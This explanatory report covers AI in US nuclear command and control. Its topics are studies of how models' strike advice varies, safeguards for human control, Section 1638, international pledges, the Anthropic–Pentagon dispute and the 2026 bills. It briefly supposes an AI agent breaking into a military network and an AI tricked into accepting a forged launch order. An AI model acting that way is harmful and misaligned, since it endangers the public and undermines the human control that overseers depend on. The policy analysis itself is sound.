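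Even the language of the question can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues tested nine models in a game where two countries compete for a resource. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Only one side had nuclear weapons, though, and launching them won the game, so the experiment shows more about the effect of language than about deterrence.

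None of these studies tested a military system, which would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and experts might disagree as often as the models did. But an officer who asks a model once, under pressure, sees only one answer and has no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

### How AI could improve warning

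AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely. In a few minutes, it can process far more sensor data than people can, so it might recognise reflections and equipment faults that would otherwise cause false alarms. It might also detect a real attack sooner. If that saved two minutes, the president could have ten minutes to decide instead of the eight in the table above. Outside a crisis, AI could look for weaknesses in the command system or search satellite images for violations of arms control agreements.

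The claim that AI would reduce false alarms is the stronger part of this case, because developers can test it on the harmless events that sensors record every day. They have no recordings of a large nuclear attack, so they can't measure as well how often the AI would miss a real one. The extra time would help only if commanders used it to deliberate. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, fears they would use AI to speed up operations at the expense of human oversight.

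### Making control operational

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the president's authority to launch means little in a world with AI unless there are specific safeguards. Four kinds of safeguards would address the problems above.

The false-alarm calculation shows the value of independent sensors. If one AI processed data from both satellites and ground radars, a single fault could produce a false alarm from one and a false confirmation from the other. Each sensor should therefore have its own software and team, and the president should be told when the sensors disagree.

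Another safeguard is to separate warning from advice. A system that reports missiles should not recommend a response, and it should not change its threshold for reporting an attack because an intelligence program considers war likely. Otherwise an error in a program like VRYAN could cause the warning system to report a reflection as an attack. The sensor reading still has to be considered alongside the political situation, but if a person does this, he can see how much each contributes to the conclusion.

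Testing should cover the people as well as the software. Mysyshyn wanted tests, under realistic time pressure, of whether operators can interrupt a system and trace its decisions. Crews could regularly face simulated false alarms so that rejecting one was familiar, provided that nobody could mistake the exercise for a real attack, as happened in 1979. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly and changing the order of the options. Investigators also need records of what the AI contributed. After a missile killed at least 168 people at an Iranian school on 28 February 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had helped select the target. The Pentagon had not published its findings by the September hearing.

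A time buffer would protect against the widest range of errors. The president could adopt a rule against launching on sensor warnings alone, or at least against launching before two independent systems had confirmed the attack. If the attack was real, the United States could lose many of its land-based missiles by waiting, and Lowther and McGiffin would object that it might also lose the president and his means of communication. The country would therefore need its submarines, as well as presidential successors and communications that could survive a first strike. But if the alarm was false, waiting would reveal the mistake, because the predicted time of impact would pass without an explosion.

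## Nuclear provisions in US law and diplomacy since 2024

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, contains a weaker version of the idea in the 2023 bill against automatic nuclear launches. Lieu and Markey wrote the section, according to Lieu's office. The 2023 bill expired on 3 January 2025.

### What Section 1638 contains

Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act opens with a non-binding sense of Congress that is mostly favourable to AI. It lists opportunities to use AI to make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure, plan more efficiently to reduce collateral damage from strikes, and model how nuclear weapons work, which helps scientists maintain them without test explosions. It also calls for "particular care" that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier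 to compromise.

Using AI to make a warning network more secure could mean having it detect hackers, which is much less risky than letting it judge whether a bright spot in sensor data is a missile. Congress neither encouraged nor discouraged the riskier use.

The rest of the section is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions how the weapons function, the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons. A positive action is one a person must take before the process can continue, such as turning a launch key. A system that launched unless an officer vetoed it would not meet this standard.

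The human action in Section 1638 comes after the president's decision. The section assumes that the president decides but sets no conditions on the AI that informs him. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised human involvement in both informing and executing the decision, and Congress wrote only the execution part into law.

The 2023 bill would have cut off money for automatic launches and defined meaningful human control, but Section 1638 does neither. An official who ignored Section 1638 would not be spending money that Congress had withheld, so the criminal penalties of the Antideficiency Act would not apply. Without a definition, one officer pressing a button could count as positive human action as much as several two-officer crews turning their keys.

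In some ways Section 1638 goes further than the bill. Under the section, a president who switched on an automatic system in a crisis would find it harder to argue that he controlled the launch by activating it, because the AI would be executing his decision without further human action. The section also applies to software that authenticates orders, which the bill did not mention. An AI that could be tricked into accepting a forged launch order would compromise a nuclear safeguard, even if crews then turned the keys by hand.

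### Whether the law requires a human in the loop

On 15 September 2026, Lieu and Markey wrote to President Trump about his coming meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping. Citing Section 1638, they said the United States "already requires" that AI not compromise the principle of a "human-in-the-loop" in the use of nuclear weapons, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*.

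This overstates their own provision. It does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise the safeguards, whereas a binding rule would normally use "shall" or "may not". American courts generally treat a statement of policy as a guide to interpreting other laws, not as an enforceable duty. A president who ordered an automatic launch system would be acting against declared US policy, but it is hard to see who could use Section 1638 alone to stop him.

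The section still has some practical value. Pentagon lawyers have to consider it when they review a new system, and members of Congress can quote it at hearings. Because it is a statute, it is also harder to undo than a Nuclear Posture Review. Elsewhere in the letter, Lieu and Markey more accurately called human control a principle that the United States "already follows". People remain in the process today mainly because of the military's own procedure of codes, crews and keys.

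### What the other nuclear powers have promised

Biden and Xi had agreed on a similar principle shortly before Section 1638 became law. They met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had sought such a commitment from China since at least that spring.

The statement is one sentence long and is not legally binding on either country. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and assessments a leader would base that decision on. This omission matters more for China than it used to, because the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe preparations to launch on warning of an attack, before enemy missiles arrive. A Chinese leader with minutes to decide would depend on software much as an American president would.

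Britain and France made a broader promise in a joint paper with the United States for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear use. Britain also said in its military AI policy that year that it would always keep its nuclear weapons under human political control.

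Russia has been less clear. In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean publicly urged Russia and China to match the American, British and French commitment. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised that November, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. It does not specify how much a machine may do before or after he decides, or how the Perimeter system would work if he were dead. The seven national promises that Jensen and colleagues count therefore differ widely in breadth.

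Nobody has a practical way to verify such promises. To confirm that a launch system waits for a person's decision, inspectors would have to examine its software and communications, and no government would show a rival how its command system works. The chip inspections that Shavit proposed for large training runs would not help, because a program that launches missiles automatically can run on very little hardware.

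However, a country gains less by breaking this promise than by cheating on a pause in AI development. A government that secretly trains a superintelligence might overtake its rivals, while one that secretly automates its launches mostly raises its risk of starting a war by accident. A secret system also cannot deter enemies who do not know about it. The main exception is a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders first and cares more about retaliation than deterrence. An unverified pledge to keep AI out of launch decisions is therefore more credible than an unverified pledge to pause AI development.

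### The letter to Trump and the September summit

Lieu and Markey asked Trump to get Xi to commit China to the principle in Section 1638. "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," they wrote. They did not accuse China of authorising such a system. Xi had already accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons in 2024, so agreeing would have been a small concession. A new pledge would have shown that his understanding with Biden still held under Trump. If Xi had accepted the wording of Section 1638, the pledge would also have covered the execution of the decision.

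IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* reports that on 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen asked for much more, including a formal agreement with China on how both countries develop, test and use advanced AI, with technical ways to check compliance. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development and called for people to keep meaningful control over military AI. They compared the task to US-Soviet arms control talks, which produced agreements with verification despite the two countries' hostility.

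The senators' letter combined the general moratorium with human control of weapons, which most proposals have kept separate. If negotiators treated the whole list as one package, renewing the nuclear pledge would have to wait for agreement on the moratorium. The two governments could renew the pledge quickly, but a verified pause would take years of technical work, and Trump opposes slowing AI down.

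After the summit, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. As far as the public announcements show, Xi did not make the pledge that Lieu and Markey had requested.

The incident channel could still reduce the nuclear danger. If an AI agent broke into a military network, the government responsible could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. This would work only if the explanation arrived quickly and the other side believed it. A channel that diplomats use every few months would be too slow in a crisis, so leaders would need something closer to the existing military hotlines.

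### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon renewed Congress's interest in limits on military AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

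During the negotiations, the Pentagon's technology chief asked hypothetically whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, according to the *Washington Post*. A defence official claimed that Amodei had told the Pentagon to call the company and work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

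There is a better case for letting a machine act quickly to shoot down a missile than to launch one, because an interceptor fired at a false alarm would usually be wasted rather than start a war. A law against launching nuclear weapons with AI would not affect missile defence. The Pentagon objected to a supplier's restrictions because it did not want to find out during a missile attack that the company interpreted its contract differently.

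A contract that allows any lawful use permits everything Congress has not forbidden. As of February 2026, Congress had declared a policy on AI in nuclear launches but had not prohibited its use in them. The Pentagon denied wanting the uses Anthropic feared, and its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. The Pentagon's leaders thus accept the principle of human control but want to apply it through their own policies, which they can adjust as technology changes.

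That is less reassuring now that Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. The dispute also showed the weakness of relying on companies, because Anthropic could withhold its own models but the Pentagon could buy others. A statute would apply whichever company supplied the software, and would spare companies from negotiating the limits of nuclear policy.

### The bills of 2026

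Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan responded in March with S. 4113, which would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons and would also restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons. Several other Democrats introduced bills in the following months. In June the Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee included a nuclear clause in its defence bill for fiscal 2027.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the committee's text on military AI to a bill by Senator Chris Coons and Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat. The text also takes substantial portions from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The nuclear clause would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

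Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would also ban using AI to select nuclear targets. The table compares the two texts with existing law.

| Text | Key wording | AI launches by itself | AI chooses targets, a person approves | AI warns of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, law since 2024 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions" | Against policy | Not covered | Not covered |
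| Gillibrand's bill | No AI for "the selection of targets" or "the execution of launching or detonating" | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Senate committee's text | No AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | Forbidden | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

Both proposals are stronger than Section 1638 because they are prohibitions. The committee's wording would leave unclear what counts as using AI "for" a decision. If an AI recommends a strike and the president agrees within a minute, the natural reading is that the president made the decision, but a stricter reader could argue that the Pentagon still used AI for it. Congress could settle this by stating whether the ban covers recommendations.

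The nuclear ban in Gillibrand's bill applies only to AI, so a simple program that launched missiles when certain sensors went off might escape it. But another clause would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy or use any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, whether or not it uses AI. There are exceptions, such as defending a base against incoming missiles. This clause would also apply during development, whereas the 2023 bill would have restricted only use.

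The bill lists nuclear targeting and launch among the "high-consequence" uses that a senior Pentagon official would have to approve before deployment, but it bans both outright a few pages later. A lawyer could argue that Congress would not have created an approval process for something it had forbidden. The ban would probably prevail because its wording is unconditional, but removing the two uses from the list would be safer.

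The approval process would address the problem of false alarms much more directly than a ban on automatic launches does, if it applied to nuclear warning systems. Gillibrand's definition of high-consequence AI mentions "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", but her list of uses that the Secretary of Defense must put in this category does not include warning systems, so it is unclear whether he would have to include them. If he did, the Pentagon would have to test them under realistic conditions, keep records that investigators could use, and prepare procedures for when they failed. A named person would need enough information to understand each system's important outputs, and the "practical ability" to override it.

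Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would cover any weapon that can identify, select or engage targets by itself, whereas the 2023 bill's definition required a weapon to both select and engage them. The design rules in Schiff's bill also apply to AI that recommends targets or courses of action in weapon systems, and they would require such a system to give its operators information about the quality of its data. An officer who learned that a missile warning rested on a single sensor would have more reason to question it.

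### Whether to ban AI from nuclear targeting

The committee's clause differs from Gillibrand's mainly in that it omits targeting. Her broader ban would bar AI from drawing up a list of targets, which would prevent a president from approving one that nobody had time to examine and avoid disputes about how much human checking is enough.

Military planners have used computers for decades to match nuclear weapons to targets. Gillibrand's bill adopts an existing legal definition of AI that includes machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations for goals people set. Read broadly, that definition could cover some of the ordinary software planners use. A ban might then stop them from using a program to find a plan that would kill fewer civilians. Congress described this use as a benefit of AI in Section 1638.

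The danger depends largely on when AI is used. Planners who prepare strike options in peacetime have months to check them, and the president can choose from a book of options that people have already reviewed. If an AI draws up a new option during an attack, there may be no time to review it. Congress could forbid the use of AI to draw up options during an attack and regulate its use in peacetime planning. Such a law would be harder to draft than either senator's proposal, but it would restrict AI where human approval is most likely to become a formality.

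### The rest of the committee's text

For weapons in general, the committee's text would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's existing directive. It would make the phrase more specific by requiring that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and switch it to manual control. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

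The text would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If this included nuclear warning systems, investigators could compare small faults before one of them caused a false alarm as serious as those of 1979 and 1980. The text would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that autonomous systems work under realistic conditions. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave the testing rules with little effect.

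The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also lists 15 consecutive sections on AI in its table of contents, including one on using AI agents "at scale and speed" and another on whether AI causes military personnel to lose skills. Skill loss matters for nuclear warning too, because officers could lose practice at spotting false alarms. The bill's own Section 1638 deals with phishing and is unrelated to the 2024 provision of the same number.

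### The fiscal 2027 defence bill in December 2026

The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 on 10 June and sent it to the full Senate five days later, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July the House passed its own version, but an attempt to take up the committee's bill failed in the Senate. The full Senate has not passed the nuclear clause, and the House has not passed it in the committee's form.

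The clause could still become law. The Senate never passed its own version of the fiscal 2025 act either. Senior members of the two committees negotiated a final text that included Section 1638, and both chambers approved it. The same negotiators can keep the clause this year, weaken it to another statement of policy, or drop it.

The larger obstacle to the nuclear clause is the rest of the bill. The clause costs almost nothing, but an argument about hundreds of billions of dollars could delay it. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies total defence spending as the hardest dispute, followed closely by how Congress should respond to possible new military action against Iran. Republicans want to finish before they hand over both chambers to the Democrats in January. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported in November that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of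 the Armed Services Committee, expected the defence policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time".

The spending talks face a deadline of 11 December, when parts of the government could shut down. Negotiations over the final defence bill were still under way on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). It is still undecided whether the nuclear clause will survive those negotiations.

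If the bill expires with this Congress in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the clause. Its prospects would probably be good, because Reed, who helped write the text it is based on, is in line to lead the Armed Services Committee. Democrats could then also try to add Gillibrand's ban on targeting. Trump could still veto the defence act over the clause, but he would have less reason to if he wants the rest of the act, especially as the Pentagon's leaders accept the clause in principle.
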